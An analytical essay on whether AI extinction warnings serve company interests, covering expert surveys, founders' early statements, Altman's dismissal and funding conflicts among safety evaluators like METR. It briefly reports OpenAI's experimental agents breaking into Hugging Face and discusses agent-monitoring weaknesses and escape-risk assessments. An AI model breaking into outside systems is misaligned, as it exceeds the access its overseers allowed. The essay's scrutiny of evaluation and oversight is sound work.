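In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander considers three theories about why AI companies warn of extinction: to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out rivals. He calls all three "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as people inside them, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

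Alexander doesn't work for an AI company, but he isn't neutral, because he is one of the best-known members of the community facing the charge. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape human control, with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose conduct is part of his evidence.

He answers only the critics who allege a deliberate plan, such as David Sacks, or Timnit Gebru when she says companies talk about superintelligence to obscure the harm they do. Alice Crary, who accepts that many longtermists are sincere, could agree with every fact he cites and still object.

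### Whether experts outside the companies are as worried

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It covered 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in some equally severe and permanent way. Seventy-two per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

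AI Impacts developed alongside MIRI and has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, so its method deserves a close look. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how Grace ran the 2023 survey, which was very similar to the 2024 one. Her team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at one of five big conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents were paid $50 each, and 2,778 people took part, about 15 per cent of those invited. The response rate for 2024 was probably lower. AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part that year, and if there were 20,000 of them, the rate was about 7 per cent.

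In 2023 each respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question, which the team assigned at random.

| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that AI advances do so within 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI does so | 10% |

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Many respondents were probably giving rough impressions rather than numbers they had worked out. Some were very gloomy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent for the question with no time limit. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023, depending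 on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Other researchers have changed such answers far more by changing the prompt. When they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That is fair, but it is also a reason not to rely much on the difference between 5 and 10.

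A more obvious worry is that frightened researchers are keener to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject were asked nearly the same question, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. AI Impacts has a good response, though. It looked separately at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 per cent. The medians for researchers in industry and in universities were both at least 5 per cent. That comparison is the nearest thing to a direct test of Alexander's first claim, although "industry" covers many employers besides the leading AI companies.

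Alexander's argument doesn't depend on a perfect sample. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2024 survey thinks the danger is nonsense, about 800 respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and most of the people surveyed had no company to promote.

Researchers gave a very different impression when O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked them in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses answers from 4,260 researchers. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment or control. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent. Asked about AI as a whole, 87 per cent thought its benefits at least balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. But their sample is no better than hers, since they invited 99,516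 people and used the answers of about 4 per cent.

Both results could be right. A researcher might see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe some day and still worry more about misinformation this year. That would be odd for anyone who took the 10 per cent literally, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 800 million. Many researchers probably believe the danger is real but don't think about it much.

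Some respondents dislike the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in 2023 and regretted it because the questions never said how AI would cause extinction. Grace admits she can't tell how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction and how many of something milder.

Defenders should be careful with other surveys too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of proving catastrophic by 2030. But the study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and one severe hurricane can cost that much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the danger may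 have persuaded the others, or people who find it implausible may not bother to read about it.

Opinion may also have moved since 2024, as AI has improved a great deal. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

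Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. That May they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

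Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. He is wrong about Hinton, who had worked at Google for ten years and resigned that spring so that he could speak freely. If anything, resigning makes his warning more credible. Bengio is a professor in Montreal. His research nonprofit, LawZero, has taken money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, but he had changed his mind two years before he founded it.

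Alexander's other independent experts include people who used to work for the companies. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he knows the subject well but isn't much of an outsider.

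Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks language models understand too little of the physical world to pose such a threat. He argues that engineers will need new designs to get much further, and can build safe goals into those designs as they go. AI has since advanced faster than his view of language models would suggest, but it is still unclear how well engineers could control a later design.

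Alexander mentions LeCun only in passing, noting that he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This hints that money explains LeCun's calm. But if warnings of doom were good for business, as Alexander's opponents claim, LeCun should be giving them. He also held his views for years before he started that company, so if early belief is evidence of sincerity, it is evidence of his sincerity too.

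### What company leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. He focuses on Dario Amodei, but other leaders also made early statements.

| Person | Early evidence of concern | Company founded later |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | In his 2008 doctoral thesis, wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and urged people to prepare in order to avert disaster | DeepMind, 2010 |
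| Dario Amodei | In October 2013, discussed MIRI's strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others | Anthropic, 2021 |
| Elon Musk | In August 2014, tweeted that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons | OpenAI, 2015; xAI, 2023 |
| Sam Altman | In February 2015, blogged that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | OpenAI, 2015 |

Amodei was a biophysicist at Stanford in 2013. The transcript of his discussion with MIRI runs to 62 pages, and Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend MIRI to GiveWell's donors the year before, also took part. Giving up his time for this shows that Amodei was plainly interested in the danger, but it doesn't show that he was then giving "the exact same warnings" he gives now, as Alexander claims he was.

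Amodei's comments in a July 2017 interview are closer to what he says today. He was then an employee of OpenAI, and he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and he hoped to persuade them to cooperate.

That year he also hired Page Hedley, whom the *Stanford Review* later put at the centre of its supposed plot, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Alexander quotes *The New Yorker*'s account of a presentation in which Hedley proposed that AI companies form a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. So the two men were discussing something like a coordinated slowdown when OpenAI had no product for a cartel to protect, nine years before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Hedley recalled that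 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the plan would help them raise money and win.

Alexander's story shows, as he intended, that Amodei was sincere. But one leader's sincerity is a poor guide to what a company will do. The story also shows that a worried employee could work at the same company as a colleague who wanted to win, and Alexander says that Brockman's side usually got its way.

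The early statements are strong evidence against a deliberate plan to use the warnings as advertising. Amodei began giving his roughly eight years before he had a company, to a handful of people who were in no position to buy anything, and Legg gave his in a doctoral thesis. The much simpler explanation is that they believed what they said.

But anyone would expect to find such statements, whatever effect the companies have had on the world. In 2010 or 2015, most computer scientists thought human-level AI was too far off to build a business around. The people willing to start a company to build it were mostly people who already thought it could be enormously powerful, and many of them had learned of the idea from the same books, blogs and conferences that described its dangers.

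Fear of AI was sometimes a reason to start an AI company. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. They announced OpenAI seven months later. If racing to build AI leads to disaster, his sincere fear will have contributed to it.

A statement from 2013 cannot show why someone says the same thing in 2026. A founder may believe it and still consider the company's interests when deciding when to say it, how forcefully, and to which officials. Internal messages about those decisions would be better evidence than old blog posts, but few are public.

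### Whether such a plot would make sense

Alexander's claim that the plot would be "incredibly dumb" fits common sense. Aircraft makers don't advertise planes by warning that the next model may kill everyone on the ground. Warnings of extinction give politicians a reason to stop a company and customers a reason to stay away. Promotion also doesn't easily explain why the companies' leaders called for AI development to slow down in 2026, or why 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

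If the warnings were advertising, one would also expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon described the opposite when he resigned from Anthropic, though he himself wanted to alarm people. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear.

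Still, companies do foolish things, and warnings about AI that don't help sell software can help a company in other ways. They may help it recruit researchers who would refuse to work for a careless company, or win the trust of officials who write the rules. The argument that such warnings would be stupid marketing works best against the crudest theory, that executives invented the danger to raise the share price.

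### The vote to remove Sam Altman

Directors with ties to effective altruism helped dismiss Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November 2023, which counts against the charge that the movement serves the company. Four of the board's six members voted to dismiss him. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither was known as an effective altruist, though D'Angelo sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

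The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The reasons that have come out since are mostly about honesty, though many people guessed that the directors had seen a frightening new AI system. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

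WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down between him and the directors. It found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI was paying for the review and had already reinstated Altman, so it had an interest in that last finding. But Toner also gives the loss of trust as the main reason, and says safety was one of the subjects on which the board could not rely on what he said. Calling the dismissal a coup by people who feared extinction is therefore misleading, especially since two executives outside the movement made the most detailed case against Altman.

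The vote did show how little some of the directors cared about protecting the business. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, which nobody trying to make OpenAI's shareholders rich would say. She had a point, because the directors of a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity have no duty to keep it in business regardless of the consequences.

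The episode gives some support to the suspicion that effective altruists favour Anthropic. A month before the vote, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever testified that in the days after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The talks failed, and there is no sign that Anthropic had a part in the dismissal. The directors were trying to save a collapsing company, and Amodei had run its research until 2020. Even so, Anthropic was a very poor choice of merger partner for a board that wanted to look impartial.

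### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although refusing put his shares at risk. Alexander values the shares at $2 million, and Kokotajlo said they were about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down the following month and he kept them, but he could not have known that would happen when he refused.

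This is strong evidence that Kokotajlo means what he says, and he says there is about an 80 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. His proposals since then would not suit a cartel either, since a cartel would want secrecy and fewer competitors. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power over AI among more companies and countries.

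But the sacrifices of people who left, like Kokotajlo, are better evidence of their own sincerity than of the sincerity of colleagues who stayed. Some of those colleagues may have needed the money or believed they could do more good inside the companies.

### Joe Carlsmith's case for working inside a company

Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, but his earlier work makes it hard to accuse him of worrying about AI only once a company had hired him. At Open Philanthropy, his team tried to explain the funder's beliefs about AI in enough detail that a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff could follow the reasoning and find the mistakes. The team modelled this on GiveWell's published analysis of bed nets. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and he soon raised it to more than 10 per cent.

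He kept these views when he took the job. In his post about the move, he says there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that, because it faces the same competitive pressure as the others. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

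Carlsmith's reason for joining Anthropic anyway is that the company will train Claude with or without him, and somebody will write the principles meant to guide its behaviour. If he would write them better than the next candidate, joining makes the world a little safer, even if the world would be safer still without any such company. People accept the same reasoning from a doctor who works in a prison without approving of the sentences.

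But thousands of employees can reason this way. Each can truthfully say that the company would carry on without them, though it could not if they all left. Careful people also bring their reputations with them, and Carlsmith's is unusually good. And he has to judge for himself how much good he is doing at Anthropic while it pays his salary.

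## Does company wealth shape what safety organisations find and say?

Readers know that Carlsmith works for Anthropic and can take that into account. Evaluators, organisations that test AI models and companies' safety practices for danger, ask the public to treat them as independent. But most depend on donations, and several of the biggest donors have owned shares in the companies being evaluated.

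### How money can bias honest people

A donor can change the balance of opinion among funded researchers without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 honest researchers think Anthropic's safeguards are adequate and 50 don't. If a donor who likes the company funds 40 from the first group and 10 from the second, 80 per cent of the funded researchers will think the safeguards are adequate. The donor may not notice the favouritism, because people tend to think an argument is better made when they agree with it.

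Donors in this field sometimes drop subjects for their own reasons. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several areas, including rationalist community building and the moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz said that such grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, as well as costing money. There is no sign that Anthropic was involved, but groups in those areas had few other funders.

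Self-censorship affects people who already have a grant. A researcher choosing between two projects may avoid the one that might embarrass a donor and sincerely think the other is more interesting. Because the avoided study never begins, there are no unpublished results for anyone to find later.

The law professor James Kwak described a subtler influence, which he called "cultural capture", in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on regulatory capture. To explain why American regulators were gentle with banks before the 2008 financial crisis, he argued that regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially, even when nobody offers them money or a job.

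All three conditions exist in AI safety. Evaluators and many company researchers share the fear that AI could be catastrophic. The company researchers have the best models and much of the prestige. METR, the best-known evaluator, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure and answers his title's question with a flat no.

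The regulators Kwak describes adopted the bankers' belief that markets could regulate themselves. An AI evaluator under the same influence would probably still worry about AI. It would more likely adopt a company's ideas about how to handle the danger, such as the idea that a leading company can't be expected to slow down alone.

### Lessons from drugs and tobacco

Medicine has the best measurements of how a sponsor's money affects research findings. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues of 75 papers. These papers compared studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out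 of 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks. So the bias probably comes from choices those checks don't cover, such as when a sponsor compares its drug with a weak rival or leaves a disappointing result unpublished.

The comparison between medicine and AI holds where a company decides which data an evaluator may see and publish, but it is weaker where the evaluator takes no fee. Medicine also has thousands of similar trials, so a bias shows up in the average result. AI evaluators have published a modest number of one-off reports, and a bias of 27 per cent among them would be undetectable.

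In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's funding of research. After scientists linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, cigarette makers set up a research council, which helped them look responsible, influence the questions scientists asked, and find academics who could help defend them. The Abdallas think technology companies' money can do the same in universities. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from these companies, though this figure doesn't show what effect the money had on their research.

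Cigarette makers, though, paid for doubt about a danger, while donors to AI safety mostly pay people who say the danger is real. If those donors also hold shares in one company, their grantees have a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI in general and a reason to go easy on that company, so anyone looking for bias has to check for both.

### Who pays for the evaluators

Few of the better-known groups take cash from AI companies. METR says it never has, though it uses "significant free tokens", the units in which companies charge for using their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, so they are less corrupting than cash, but they save it a large bill.

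Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, took cash from OpenAI and handled the arrangement badly. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had paid for the work, and the contract stopped Epoch from saying so until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was funding them. OpenAI could see most of the problems and answers, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu later said they should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

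Coefficient Giving, which gives away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, matters much more than any company. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million in grants from it between March 2025 and October 2026, including $22.7 million in the last month. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

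| Organisation | Money from Coefficient Giving | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $10 million through the RAND Corporation, according to Gyges | The Audacious Project, Pew, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and many others |
| Epoch AI | At least $34.6 million since March 2025 | Smaller donors; OpenAI for FrontierMath |
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant | |
| Apollo Research | Early grants | The Survival and Flourishing Fund; has a product, Watcher, for monitoring AI agents |
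| MIRI | Last large grant in 2020 | Cryptocurrency donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Main funder of its magazine, *Transformer* | The Future of Life Institute |

METR has the most varied donors of the six, but some of them are connected to Anthropic in other ways. Schmidt Sciences gives away Eric Schmidt's money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also recommends grants to METR, gives away mainly Jaan Tallinn's. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has bought Anthropic shares. None of these donors needs Anthropic to succeed to stay rich, which makes them less worrying than a donor whose wealth is in a single asset. Still, their interests are less varied than the number of donors suggests.

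Gifts from AI companies' employees could soon exceed all of this. METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" such employees. Their money may still be able to reach METR through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which METR does accept. If an Anthropic engineer gave to a pooled fund and its managers chose METR, the engineer would not have directed the gift.

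### Moskovitz's shares and the claim about METR

Days after Dario Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator to place inside AI companies, a commentator posting as kevinnbass (2026) called for a congressional investigation, writing, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He said METR depended on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, which by his account rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and made up most of the Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio. He argued that METR could not risk hurting Anthropic because Good Ventures funds the groups that fund METR.

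Moskovitz and Tuna have not disclosed which nonprofit received their stake, so the first link in this chain is plausible but unconfirmed. If the figures are right, the stake's value grew fifteenfold, to nearly as much as all the money Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

Giving the shares to the nonprofit leaves the conflict in place, because the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, and the stock-market listing has made selling much easier.

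"Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz told *The New York Times*, in a statement that Matrice Jacobine reproduces. He added that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. He said this even though a slowdown might well reduce the value of his shares, so he seems unlikely to punish METR for a report that led to one.

The link to METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded, but METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The best evidence for the link is the $10 million from RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the money for METR, but admits he can't prove it.

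METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sought about $15 million for 2026, or about $5 million for each of three main lines of work. If the $10 million in RAND money was for one year, it would cover two-thirds of that total, and losing it would be a crisis. If it was spread over three years, it would cover less than a quarter each year, and losing it would be a smaller setback.

METR has a substantial indirect link to Moskovitz, a funder whose wealth probably rises with the value of Anthropic's shares. But Anthropic does not pay METR, and nobody has shown that METR would collapse without Moskovitz's money. It would help if METR published how much each large donor gives, as Epoch does.

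### The gifts that have not arrived yet

A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price from its listing level would remove $11.2 billion from the founders' $112 billion pledge.

One ten-thousandth of the pledge is $11.2 million. If an evaluator could expect to receive that much over the years, and it published a report that permanently lowered the share price by 10 per cent, it would lose $1.12 million. That is a few researchers' salaries, and an honest director might well accept the loss.

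For an effective altruist, the moral pressure is harder to resist. At $5,000 per life saved, $11.2 billion would save more than two million people, if charities as good as GiveWell's best could absorb that much. A director who takes such sums seriously could, without being greedy, feel a particular duty to make sure an alarming report about Anthropic is right, and so hold it to a higher standard than a reassuring one. By the same arithmetic, preventing a catastrophe matters far more than any donation, but the director can see the donations and has to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

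In 2026, before Anthropic went public, one effective altruist described the wider worry. Effective altruists who joined AI companies out of concern for safety have become rich there. They will now give through advisers and funds that the movement built, and some of the money will reach the organisations that watch over their employers. The writer borrowed the name Moloch from Scott Alexander, who used it for bad outcomes that no individual wants but competition produces, and conceded that it only partly fits because these people are cooperating.

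An obvious objection is that a community is simply funding what it believes in. The writer answers that capture begins when a recipient can no longer publish something that threatens its funder, even if it never needs to. An institute that depends on a drug company's money has this problem even if the drug is good and the scientists are honest. This is a sound reason to design institutions carefully, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular group is captured, because an ability that is never used can't be observed.

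To their credit, the writer made predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will grow to more than 40 per cent of the funding of AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators friendlier to Anthropic, unless governments or other donors outside the industry step in.

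The writer would admit to being wrong if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. These tests overlap. If 45 per cent of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55 per cent from outside the industry, the first prediction would come true, but half of the condition for abandoning the theory would also be met. METR might also grow slowly only because it turns away employees' gifts. The second prediction is the most useful, although donors who sincerely think a halt is a bad idea would produce the same result as donors protecting their shares.

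Readers suggested that the selection starts earlier, when Anthropic decides whom to hire. One said that posts like this had appeared about once a month since FTX collapsed, and that powerful people in the movement almost never replied.

### Damaging findings that funded groups have published

METR has embarrassed Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

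In November METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR also compared the public version of that report with a private one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only people with access to the private version could have noticed the difference.

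METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, during three weeks inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Epoch, whose FrontierMath benchmark OpenAI had funded, tested the released version of o3 on it in April 2025 and published a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had announced more than 25 per cent, apparently using a different version of the model and more computing power.

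Groups with the same donors have also demanded binding limits. Encode gets money from a fund supported by Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, yet its lawyer Nathan Calvin published the long list of complaints about the company. Mowshowitz records that Amodei told Calvin he was "a fan" of his investigative work, and that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism nearly every day. Amodei may mean it, but it is also wise to say this to a critic with a large audience.

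A sceptic can point out that METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. This is weak evidence either way, because an honest evaluator would also have agreed if the risk was low. METR's criticisms are stronger evidence of its independence, because a captured evaluator would have had no reason to mention a miscounted survey answer. A better test would be for two evaluators with different funders to review the same company's evidence without consulting each other.

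### Findings that companies cut, or that nobody looked for

METR's longest assessment inside Anthropic ran from August to October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

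Bot Mutiny lists other limits that METR disclosed. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have helped anyone judge the company's claim to put safety first. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies.

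In an earlier project, in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the assessment. For example, it offered a "silent exit", which would let a company withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers could not tell from the report whether a fifth company had joined and left after bad results. METR also removed some interesting supporting details without marking each removal, and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

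Most of these compromises come from the companies' control of access and are only loosely connected to donations. An evaluator funded entirely by government grants would face the same redactions and would also fear not being invited back. Critics who trace funding between organisations are probably focusing on the smaller problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and habits, which nobody can see by testing a model from outside. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work on their premises.

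| Evaluator | Company | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access like an employee's; Anthropic can't veto reports but can require some redactions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited by agreed rules |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, to review OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment |

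Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic nevertheless pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also earns money by helping clients use Claude. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better.

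Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client easily. METR takes no fee, but it could not do this kind of work if the companies denied it access. Accenture may therefore be less dependent than METR, even though it is paid, but it has less experience of the subject and an obvious wish to keep a customer happy.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees that the programme does not keep Altman's promise. OpenAI can remove confidential information from reports and ask for delays. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded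 Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers at least tell how much an evaluator could not see.

OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Anthropic bought a small stake in Goodfire in 2025. If share ownership biases evaluators, OpenAI has accepted an assessor with a reason to favour its main rival.

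### Whether the safeguards are good enough

The test in METR's conflict policy is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after learning about its staff's conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says he thinks the whole field fails this test. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which then funded those companies' inspectors. His concern is whether the public can be expected to trust the result, and he doesn't accuse individuals of dishonesty. He is probably right about public trust, since few people will study a chart of grants before deciding.

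METR does apply its rules. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member was discussing a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But a ban on company money can't prevent staff from being offered jobs at the companies they assess. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and so competes with them for staff. Skilled staff at METR know which other employers would hire them and how much they would pay.

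Gyges would hold METR to the standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Under that rule METR might have to stop judging Anthropic altogether. In a field this small, strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. One effective altruist grant fund faced the same problem, decided that few conflicts of interest should block a grant, and promised to disclose them instead. Disclosure helps readers discount what they are told but doesn't remove the bias. Gyges also proposes that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would be cheap and would do METR little harm if its account of itself is accurate.

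The number of evaluators may matter more than their friendships. Six METR staff among about 5,300 Anthropic employees can examine the questions they choose, but they are too few to monitor the company.

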